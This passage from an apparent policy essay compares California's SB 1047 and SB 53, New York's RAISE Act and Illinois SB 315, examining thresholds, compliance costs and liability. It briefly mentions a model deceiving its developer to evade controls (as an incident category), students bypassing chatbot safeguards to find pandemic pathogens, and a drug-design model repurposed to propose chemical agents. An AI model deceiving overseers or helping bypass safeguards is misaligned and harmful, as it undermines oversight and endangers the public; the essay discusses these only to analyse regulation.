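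Supporters of the bill gave that second reason in an analysis that called the amended version "a strong framework" and said the changes clarified and strengthened the bill. Legislators who wanted a tougher bill thus used an argument that its opponents had supplied. The committee might have removed the exemption anyway.

Its second reason is also hard to reconcile with the no-burden argument, because once size alone justifies the duties, a developer cannot escape them by showing that its model is safe. The same analysis acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". Its remedy was to let the new state office revise the computation threshold from 2027. This would eventually have helped developers of harmless models as a group, but not an individual developer with good test results.

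### What triggers a duty under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 has no equivalent exemption. It imposes some duties only if a danger is found and others regardless. The table sorts these duties for a developer large enough to be subject to all of them.

| Duty under SB 53 | What brings it into play | If AI catastrophes are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it yearly | Being a large frontier developer | Still owed |
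| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of its risk assessments | Releasing the model | Still owed |
| Send the state summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models | A regular schedule, normally every three months | Still owed |
| Apply mitigations | Thresholds and test results, as the developer's own framework describes them | Owed only if tests cross a threshold or the framework requires them anyway |
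| Report critical safety incidents | An incident, such as loss of control of a model that injures someone | Rarely owed |

The last row is marked "rarely" because the definition of an incident includes events less severe than a catastrophe. A theft of model weights that leads to a single injury would count. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, would also count, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

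The amended RAISE Act also has both fixed duties, including its disclosure filing, and duties triggered only if a danger is found. The original version's ban on deployment was a triggered duty, but the amendments removed it.

In both laws, the duties that certainly apply are mostly fixed requirements to write documents, publish them and report to the state. Their cost is a separate question. The potentially expensive duties, such as holding back a model or locking down its weights, are conditional, and each developer sets the conditions in its own framework. A skeptical developer who is confident that dangerous capabilities will never appear can write a framework that requires almost nothing until they do. This helps the no-burden argument a good deal, but it also means that the law's strictness depends on what each developer writes.

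### How the companies' own commitments fared

The companies' voluntary policies have the same weakness. Karnofsky counted three relatively detailed ones in 2024 and reported that sixteen companies had announced plans to write similar frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranked capabilities from "low" to "critical" and barred the company from releasing a model still rated above "medium" after mitigation. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels without specifying which mitigations applied to each. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied each set of capabilities to a level of security and safeguards, and committed the company to pause deployment and development as needed to maintain them.

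Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, a change Transformer reported under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A pause had depended on what Anthropic's models could do, and now it also depended on the size of the company's lead.

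The rewrite is some evidence against treating triggered duties as free. A company that was certain its tests would never trigger a pause would lose nothing by keeping the promise, so it would have little reason to weaken it. The change suggests that a developer with direct access to frontier models thought the condition for a pause might be met, or that its tests might fail to rule it out, and that pausing alone would then be expensive. But Anthropic has long taken catastrophic risk seriously, so its view does not show that a skeptic should expect these duties to cost anything.

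A legal duty can reduce that expense by binding competitors too. SB 53 does this only to a limited extent because each developer sets its own thresholds and can change them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law would not stop it from adding an exception that applies if it falls behind a rival.

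## Compute, cost and revenue thresholds

Under SB 53, each covered developer writes its own safety framework, but the statute sets the thresholds for coverage. The version of the no-burden argument that relies on the law's scope works only if those thresholds are so high that the law covers just a few rich companies.

### Who the laws cover

SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the computation cost more than $100 million. Under the text in AGORA, the developer had to calculate that cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips couldn't use its own lower costs to stay below the threshold. Salaries and data did not count towards the $100 million.

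A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. Below either threshold, responsibility could stay with the original developer, which mattered most for open-weight models.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* notes that the bill would also have applied to some companies that don't train models. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to record the identity, payment details and business purpose of any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model. They would also have needed a way to shut down that customer's models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such requirements.

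SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, dropped the cost test and added a revenue test. The signed text, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tuned with another 3 × 10^25 is therefore a frontier model. If its developer, together with affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the developer is a "large frontier developer" and must meet the full set of duties.

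A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has far fewer obligations. It must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The law's $1 million penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original version combined the 10^26 threshold with a $100 million cost test. It also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one that keeps many of its abilities. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a model distilled from a frontier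 model would also have counted as a frontier model if the developer spent at least $5 million distilling it.

Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act uses California's two tests and has no distillation rule. Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the enacted version of Illinois's SB 315 uses the same two tests.

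The table applies these tests to some invented companies.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| A startup that builds an app on another company's model | No duties | No duties |
| A company that spends $8 million fine-tuning another company's frontier model | No developer duties | No duties |
| A company with $50 million in revenue that trains a model just above 10^26 FLOP for $140 million | All developer duties | Basic duties |
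| The same company, if the training costs $70 million | No duties | Basic duties |
| A company with $5 billion in revenue whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | No duties |
| A company with $5 billion in revenue that trains a model just above 10^26 FLOP for $140 million | All developer duties | All duties |

The later laws don't cover the fine-tuning company because California and New York count only the computation that a developer has itself used or intends to use, not the computation that went into somebody else's model. The Illinois General Assembly text is briefer on this point, but the natural reading is the same.

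The company with $50 million in revenue shows a weakness in the revenue test, which measures whether a company can afford the duties but is a poor guide to what its models can do. A startup that spent a billion dollars of investors' money on the most capable model in the world would owe only the basic duties if it had no revenue yet, whereas SB 1047 would have given it the same duties as Google.

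### What 10^26 operations cost

Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. These are round numbers chosen for illustration. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then costs about $139 million:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69.4 million × $2 = about $139 million

With 20,000 chips, the run would take almost five months. A model slightly above 10^26 FLOP would meet both parts of SB 1047's test.

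If the rental price halves to $1 an hour, the same run costs about $69 million, and SB 1047 would not have applied to it. SB 53 still applies, because the number of operations hasn't changed. A chip that works twice as fast at the same hourly price has the same effect. Below $1.44 an hour, a developer could have exceeded 10^26 FLOP without SB 1047 applying. At $1 an hour, it could have used up to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP.

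As computation gets cheaper, the two kinds of law cover increasingly different models. SB 1047 would have stopped covering models that had become cheap enough to train to fall below its dollar threshold. The bill adjusted its dollar figures each year for consumer inflation but not for the price of chips. A test based only on computation keeps covering those models and gradually applies to companies with less money. At 25 cents per chip-hour, a company could reach 10^26 FLOP for about $17 million, which many startups could afford.

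The premise that covered developers are rich was close to true by definition under SB 1047, since a company had to use $100 million worth of computation on one model, or $10 million worth on fine-tuning an already expensive one. Under the later laws, crossing the 10^26 threshold is less and less of a guarantee that a company is rich, so the revenue test has to identify the rich companies. It does this fairly well, because a poor company that crosses 10^26 owes only the basic duties.

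Under the fine-tuning test, by contrast, the amount of computation would have determined who was covered, because 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million at $2 an hour, far above the $10 million floor. The floor would have mattered only if the price fell below 48 cents an hour.

### How many companies that is

Supporters of SB 1047 said in August 2024 that no existing model met the bill's thresholds. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, supporters promised that the requirements would apply only to "an extremely small set of AI developers".

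Later counts are small but uncertain. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* says three models meet SB 53's thresholds, from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. The same page describes $10 million fines and a rulemaking power for the Attorney General, both of which legislators removed before the bill passed, so its count deserves some caution too. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that "only a handful" of models exceed 10^26 FLOP. Developers seldom publish how much computation they used, so outsiders have to estimate it, and "a handful" may well be too low.

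Crowell & Moring also cite a projection by unnamed analysts of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is roughly right, "few" will not be accurate for long. The number of companies will grow more slowly than the number of models, since one developer can train several, and Assembly Member Bores's guess of about ten companies could hold for a while. But if developers averaged five models each, 200 models would mean 40 developers. Moving elsewhere would not exempt them, because the laws apply to any company whose models are available to users in these states.

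The scope form of the argument holds for companies below the thresholds. A startup that trains a model with 10^24 FLOP has no obligations under any of the four laws, and would still have none if a terrorist used another company's frontier model to start an epidemic.

The thresholds are a good answer to startups worried about costs, but they don't protect companies above them, such as Google, Meta and OpenAI. A large developer in Illinois will have to hire an auditor every year even if its models could never hurt anyone. Supporters can argue that such a company will barely notice the expense, but they need evidence of what the duties cost, because the height of the threshold doesn't establish that.

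### Whether size is a good guide to danger

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it targeted, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought the bill covered too much, because it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

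Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he explicitly disagreed with anyone who thought there was "no problem here to solve". He could have accepted every step of the scope form of the argument and still vetoed the bill, because he objected to its narrowness, which supporters had promoted as a virtue. If he was right about small models, the obvious fix would be a law that covers more companies, including many that the thresholds were meant to exempt.

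His message gives no example of a dangerous small model, but *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, describes one. In 2022, researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new molecules that might be deadlier than known ones. These were only designs, and someone would still have to make and use the chemicals. SB 53 would exclude a system like this at any size because, unlike SB 1047, it covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

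The committee also cites a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, much like the one in Bores's op-ed, in which students got around chatbots' safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. If supporters were right that no model met SB 1047's test in August 2024, these chatbots did not meet it either, and legislators were citing the dangers of models that their own bills would not have covered. A defender of the thresholds can reply that the chatbots were only an early sign of a problem that would become serious in larger models. That may be right, but it makes the exercise weaker evidence than it first appears.

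Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. The committee repeats a projection that the largest models will use about 100 times as much computation in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. If so, the largest models of 2026 will use only 1 percent as much computation as the largest of 2030. A fixed threshold would by then apply to many models far behind the frontier.

As training methods improve, a given ability takes less computation to achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $17 million. No version of the 10^26 test would cover a model trained with that much computation. The committee accepted that the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall and that computation may stop being the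 best stand-in for catastrophic risk.

The better defense of a compute threshold is that it only determines which developers have to look for danger. If new abilities usually appear first in the largest models, requiring their developers to test and report gives everyone else some warning before smaller models catch up. This supports a threshold near the frontier, but it also implies that the threshold should move with the frontier. The European Union's AI Act uses a default of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, and lets regulators consider other factors, such as benchmark results and the number of business users. A scientific panel can also flag a risky model that falls below the threshold.

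A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and a revenue test that is even less related to a system's actual risks. The two decisions may still be consistent, because a crude threshold does less harm when the duties it triggers are light, and SB 53 at least requires a yearly review of its definitions.

### Whether a narrow law leads to a wide one

A skeptic who accepts that today's thresholds exempt almost everyone may still expect a legislature to lower them once it has accepted the principle of regulating catastrophes the skeptic considers imaginary. Calvin and Aaronson both thought fear of such a first step was behind the opposition to SB 1047.

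The worry that the law will later reach small developers has some basis. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." Someone who believes in the risks has good reason to extend the law as dangerous abilities get cheaper to develop. The thresholds therefore protect small developers now even if the risk is real, but in that case the protection may not last.

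SB 1047 was the law that could most obviously have been widened, because it let a state agency change the thresholds. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have had to update both computing thresholds every year so that they applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, would have had to approve the changes.

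But the agency could not change the dollar thresholds, as *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* also points out. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a new model trained with less than that would have stayed outside the bill even if the agency had cut the computation threshold to zero. At $1 per chip-hour, cutting the computation threshold would have brought no additional developers under the bill, because the cost threshold was already the stricter of the two.

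The agency had more discretion over the fine-tuning threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, the $10 million floor buys 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agency could have lowered the effective threshold to about a quarter of the original 3 × 10^25. It could also have increased the burden on companies already covered by issuing binding audit rules and more detailed safety guidance each year. Only a new act of the legislature could have extended the bill to an ordinary startup.

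Legislatures have since had several chances to widen the scope of regulation, but they have mostly narrowed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes made to SB 53 in response to opponents' concerns. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the bill covered and instead had the Department of Technology recommend changes, which only the legislature can make. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The signed law also blocks cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

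New York's amendments removed the distillation rule. They also dropped the $100 million cost test, which extended the law to cheaper models above 10^26 FLOP. Developers of those models have only the basic duties unless they meet the revenue test.

The worry has more support for the requirements placed on large companies. Illinois kept California's thresholds in 2026 but required the yearly audits that California's legislators had dropped ten months earlier, so a company that opposed SB 53 because it expected other states to ask for more was partly right. The New York State Senate text lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting and publication requirements, but gives it no express power to change the thresholds.

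Some proposals would apply similar rules to other companies. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, Didech's Illinois House bill, would require large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers to publish a public safety and child protection plan. This looks like the kind of extension opponents feared, although the child-protection part responds to a different concern and might have been proposed without any frontier AI law.

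The record so far gives small developers little reason to fear that these laws are a first step toward broader ones. But opponents can fairly say that their resistance helped keep the laws narrow. The official reviews have also barely begun. California's first recommendations on the definitions are due by January 1, 2027, and the first reports that may propose changes to the New York and Illinois laws are due in 2028 and 2029.

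## Duties owed even if the risk is imaginary

If the risk is imaginary, a law's cost depends mostly on its fixed duties, whose cost is F in the earlier formula. The table shows the duties a large developer would still owe if it trained a completely harmless model and its tests confirmed this.

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
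| Test for dangerous abilities | Yes | As its own plan provides | As its own plan provides | As its own plan provides |
| Protect the weights from theft | Yes | As its own plan provides | As its own plan provides | As its own plan provides |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Report safety incidents | Only if one occurs | Only if one occurs | Only if one occurs | Only if one occurs |
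| Hire an outside auditor | Every year | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No new duty | Yes |

For a large developer, "costs nothing" is literally false under all four laws. The developer must at least pay someone to write the plan, keep it up to date and check that the company follows it.

Several of these duties are probably cheap. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can already switch it off, and Wiener pointed out that SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only copies in the developer's possession. Protecting the weights also protects a trade secret, so a company has reason to do it whether or not it fears terrorists. Whistleblower protection takes some administration. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and send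 monthly updates to employees who use it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the internal channel requirement as covering smaller frontier developers too.

Testing and audits could cost a good deal more, and the evidence on how much more is poor.

### What compliance might cost

Legislatures mostly estimate what a bill will cost the state. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that the Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some outside consultants. The analysis gives no figure for developers. It also concerns the July 2025 text, under which the Attorney General would have received the incident reports that now go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.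 Still, it points to a cost that the formula leaves out. Taxpayers have to pay officials to run a reporting system even if there is never a catastrophe to report.

New York and Illinois pass some of this expense on to developers through fees, and a state with a larger regulator could pass on much more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that a separate proposed ballot measure, which would create a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies, would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Payments from those companies would generally cover this cost. If ten companies split an annual cost of $30 million equally, each would owe $3 million a year on top of its own compliance costs.

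The most detailed estimate of developers' own costs comes from Europe. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were stricter than the other proposals then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American laws, its figures are:

- €644,042 for internal testing, by five extra staff working for a little over five months at San Francisco salaries
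- €410,201 for outside evaluation, with experts at $3,000 a day and a 90 percent chance that the model fails the first time and needs a second round
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system, based mainly on the European Commission's own estimates for other AI products

These add up to about €1.4 million, or $1.5 million at the exchange rate the memo uses.

The Future Society reports this $1.5 million as 0.07 percent of the investment in the model, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as investment. Its total of almost €2 billion includes the full price of the chips and other hardware, which the developer could use again for its next model. The Future Society defends this on the grounds that frontier developers often have to buy their own chips. But SB 1047 measured the cost of a training run by the market price of renting computation. For a run that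 costs $100 million by that measure, $1.5 million is 1.5 percent, about twenty times the published share.

The estimate covers only work the rules would add, so it excludes the safety testing companies were already doing. It does not price cybersecurity or delay separately. Delay could matter more than salaries because, under the memo's assumptions, a strict outside evaluation takes up to three months. If waiting for an evaluator cost a developer $5 million a month in lost profit, a one-month delay would cost more than three times the whole compliance budget. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by letting the developer publish its report on the day it releases the model.

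The memo names no funder. The Future Society used the result to recommend stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, so it had an interest in a low cost estimate. However, some of the memo's assumptions, such as the failure rate, raise the estimate.

A critic of the RAISE Act arrived at a similar amount by a much weaker method. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an op-ed for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart describes the initial burden as effectively one full-time employee. At $500 an hour, a deliberately high rate chosen here to favor the critics' case, the first year would cost about $0.5 million to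 $1.4 million.

Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable, but it could equally mean that chatbots are bad at predicting them. His earlier study for AEI, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, has the same problem. It calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and then compares official figures for other rules with chatbots' guesses. The guesses were much higher, which the study treats as evidence that officials underestimate costs. Without a record of what companies spent, nobody can tell which figures were wrong.

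Opponents of SB 1047 had their own study, Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce hosts on one of its websites. It predicts that "substantial portions" of California's AI industry would shut down or leave the state, but it does not estimate compliance costs. Most of its pages describe how much money and employment the industry brings to California, which shows how much the state could lose but gives no reason to expect the loss. The study bases its claim that startups might fall under the bill on an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. It also reports that California's capital gains tax revenue rose 32 percent, from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion, when the increase was actually 132 percent. The study does not say who paid for it.

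When critics predicted that companies would leave California, Wiener replied that moving its head office would not help a company that still did business in the state. He added that people had wrongly made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law. His first point is a strong argument against relocating. A company could still keep a product out of California, as Meta had recently done in Europe with some of its models, but it would then lose its customers there.

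Figures for European AI companies in general are even less useful here. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. The two estimates cannot both apply to frontier models, because 17 percent of a $100 million training run would be $17 million, while €400,000 would be less than half of one percent of it. Much of the work, such as setting up a quality management system, costs about the same regardless of model size, so a percentage taken from small projects will probably be far too high for a large one.

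The next table puts the usable estimates on the same scale, along with the guesses by Nathan Calvin and Scott Alexander described earlier.

| Estimate | Amount | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society, for the EU draft | $1.5 million per model | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Rinehart, for the RAISE Act, at $500 an hour | $0.5 million to $1.4 million in the first year | 0.5% to 1.4% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
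| Calvin, for SB 1047 | $1 million to $9 million | 1% to 9% | 0.2% to 1.8% |
| Alexander, for SB 1047's safety testing | Under $1 million | Under 1% | Under 0.2% |

None of these is a sound estimate of what any of the four laws costs. One concerns a European draft that later changed, one comes from chatbots, and two are informed guesses. A think tank seeking stricter rules and a critic of regulation both estimated about $1 million, which is mildly reassuring for supporters, but they were pricing different tasks, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

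The uncertainty matters more for companies with less revenue. If the true figure were $15 million, ten times The Future Society's, it would be negligible for a company with $50 billion in revenue but not for one with $500 million, which would spend 3 percent of its revenue. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a company that had raised enough money for a $140 million training run but had only $50 million in revenue would have spent 3 percent of its revenue even at The Future Society's figure.

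### Work the companies had already promised to do

Supporters have good reason to think the added cost is small. In their view, the law adds only paperwork because developers have already promised to do the safety work. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and protect unreleased weights. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Wiener told Representative Lofgren, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the heart of the bill was to make the largest developers perform safety evaluations "that they have repeatedly committed to perform."

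This reply works best for SB 53 and similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, international and voluntary rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that modest state bills mirroring industry practice had become law while the most demanding ones had failed. The reply works less well for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, whose safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices," according to the Georgetown research center CSET. SB 1047's testing and cybersecurity duties resembled companies' voluntary promises, but its yearly outside audit and court-enforceable standard of care went further.

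Companies can also drop a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but they can't drop a legal duty. Wiener saw this as the reason to legislate, since the public "should not have to rely on voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments." But the difference weakens the claim that the law adds little cost, especially if the skeptics are right. Suppose a company tests its models every year for ten years, finds nothing, and sees no harm anywhere in the industry. It might reasonably conclude that the danger was imaginary. If it had only promised to test, it could stop and save the money. SB 1047 would have required it to keep testing. SB 53 would let it cut most of the tests from its framework but would still require the paperwork.

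Requiring companies to do the safety work they have promised adds little cost at first, when they intend to do it anyway, and more later if the risks never appear. Supporters can reply that a legislature could repeal the law after ten uneventful years. That would help, but legislatures are often slow to repeal laws that nobody outside a small industry notices.

Legal duties also create work for lawyers. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to SB 53 for general counsel, advises them to work out which employees the whistleblower rules protect, put the state filings on a calendar and identify every use that might count as "deployment" of a model. They also have to decide when they have "discovered" an incident, because the 15-day reporting deadline starts then and the law does not define the word.

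Penalties make this work more careful and more expensive. A company that exaggerated its precautions in a voluntary safety policy used to risk mainly embarrassment. Under SB 53, a materially false statement about its compliance can cost a large developer up to $1 million. Lawyers will want to read every sentence of the framework, and engineers will have to keep records showing that they followed it. Some of this makes the promises more reliable, as supporters want, but it may also encourage companies to promise less or write more vaguely.

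Whistleblower claims can also be costly, and they can arise without a catastrophe. According to Mondaq, once an employee shows that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had independent and legitimate reasons for its actions. A court that orders the company to stop may also make it pay the employee's legal fees. A developer of harmless models could face such a case after dismissing someone who sincerely but wrongly believed that a model was dangerous.

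Compliance costs rise more slowly than the number of states a developer must comply in. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as identical in scope, apart from a few qualifiers in New York's. A developer can probably use nearly the same framework in California, New York and Illinois, but it needs separate filings and an incident procedure that meets the shorter 72-hour deadline.

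The Illinois audit is a larger addition. Under SB 315, developers will publish a redacted summary of each audit and send the full report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. There seems to be no good public estimate of the audit's cost. The nearest figure is the roughly $440,000 that The Future Society allowed for outside evaluation of a model at 10^26 FLOP, but evaluating a model differs from checking whether a company followed its own plan. The market for these audits is also just beginning to form. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that create standards and a state registry for independent AI auditors, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. A larger supply of qualified auditors would lower prices, but stricter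 standards would raise them.

### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's answer

In a letter to Wiener dated August 7, 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, raised a different problem with the fixed duties (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that SB 1047 required companies to follow guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, that "does not yet exist." There were also no standardized tests that would let a developer confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm. A company might therefore spend money on compliance without knowing whether it had done enough, and the public might get little safety in return.

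Wiener replied four days later. He pointed out that NIST had just published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, and he cited the Seoul commitments as evidence that standards were emerging. He said the bill referred to outside standards so that its requirements could improve as the field did, and that waiting until the standards were completely clear would mean never passing a law.

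Both were partly right. A draft gives a company something to work from, but Lofgren was correct that NIST had not issued final guidance. Her objection is much stronger against SB 1047 than against the laws that followed it, because the effect of missing guidance on costs depends on who decides whether a developer has done enough. Under SB 1047 that could have been a court applying a standard of reasonable care, so an anxious company had reason to pay for more tests and legal advice than it needed. SB 53 lets the developer choose its own methods, and without official standards it is free to choose cheap ones.

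She also argued that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Wiener answered that California's legislature considers most proposals one at a time, so nobody should expect a single bill to deal with everything. He listed nine other AI bills before the legislature that session, on subjects including deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. More than 50 AI bills had been introduced, and some 30 were still under consideration. He added that several of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills.

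This is a convincing defense of the legislature, which was plainly able to work on both kinds of risk, but it does not settle how the companies would divide their effort. A researcher who spends five months testing whether a model can help design a virus cannot spend those months testing it for racial bias. If the virus risk is imaginary, the public loses the benefit of the other work, and that loss does not appear in the compliance budget. The loss is small if the company hires five more people, as The Future Society assumed, and larger if it reassigns existing staff. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so some reassignment seems likely.

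Lofgren objected to some of the bill's fixed duties, but she supported its whistleblower protections and planned public computing cluster even though she thought there was little evidence of catastrophic risk. Her position suggests that some of these duties may be worth their cost even if no catastrophe is possible, which is a better argument for them than the claim that they are free. Protecting employees who report that a company is lying about its tests is useful whatever the tests are for. The argument is weaker for a yearly audit of precautions against nerve agents, which has much less value if no model can help make one.

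Lofgren commended Newsom for his veto and repeated that an AI risk framework should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI*, 2024).

### SB 53 in practice

Company spending on SB 53 since it took effect in January 2026 would be better evidence than any of the forecasts, but very little of it is visible from outside. Developers must post their frameworks and model reports on their websites, but their quarterly risk summaries are confidential. Skadden notes that incident reports are exempt from public records laws to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and that the Office of Emergency Services will publish only yearly summaries that don't identify companies. This confidentiality makes reporting less harmful to developers, since they don't have to disclose their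 mistakes to rivals, but it also makes the law harder for outsiders to evaluate.

Early accounts describe a system the state was still setting up. Mondaq's guide reported that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details to use in the meantime. In February 2026 Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Neither account describes a fine or a lawsuit, but their absence means little because the law was only weeks old.

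At the same event, Wiener predicted that a requirement for outside audits could return under California's next governor. He also called opposition from OpenAI and similar companies healthy, because it showed that the law was "actually doing something." That may be true, but it fits awkwardly with the claim that the law only requires companies to do what they had already promised. The Attorney General has to go to court to collect a penalty, so any fine under SB 53 should leave a public record. The law does not require developers to disclose their compliance spending, so estimates of F will remain rough unless some choose to disclose it.

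## Liability and the fear of being sued

The liability term in the cost formula, hL, is zero only if courts never blame a harmless model. Critics of SB 1047 had some reason to doubt that courts would always avoid this mistake, even though liability seems the most likely of these laws' costs to be zero if the risks are imaginary.

### Liability that scales with risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes the fullest case that skeptics and believers can both accept liability. Legislators who write safety rules in advance have to decide how strict to make them based on how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree widely about that. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) argues that liability avoids this problem because it "scales automatically with risk."

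Suppose one developer thinks its models could help a terrorist and another thinks this is nonsense. The worried developer spends money on safeguards because it expects to pay for any harm. The other spends nothing, and if it is right, it never owes anything. The developers and the legislature don't have to agree on whether the risk is real.

The economics of AI harm are the same as those of pollution. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, calls the danger from frontier AI a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. When a customer uses a model to build a weapon, neither the customer nor the developer pays the victims unless a court makes them. If the developer has to pay, it has reason to keep spending on safety as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. This reasoning covers only liability, so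 it doesn't depend on testing being free, as the trigger form of the no-burden argument does.

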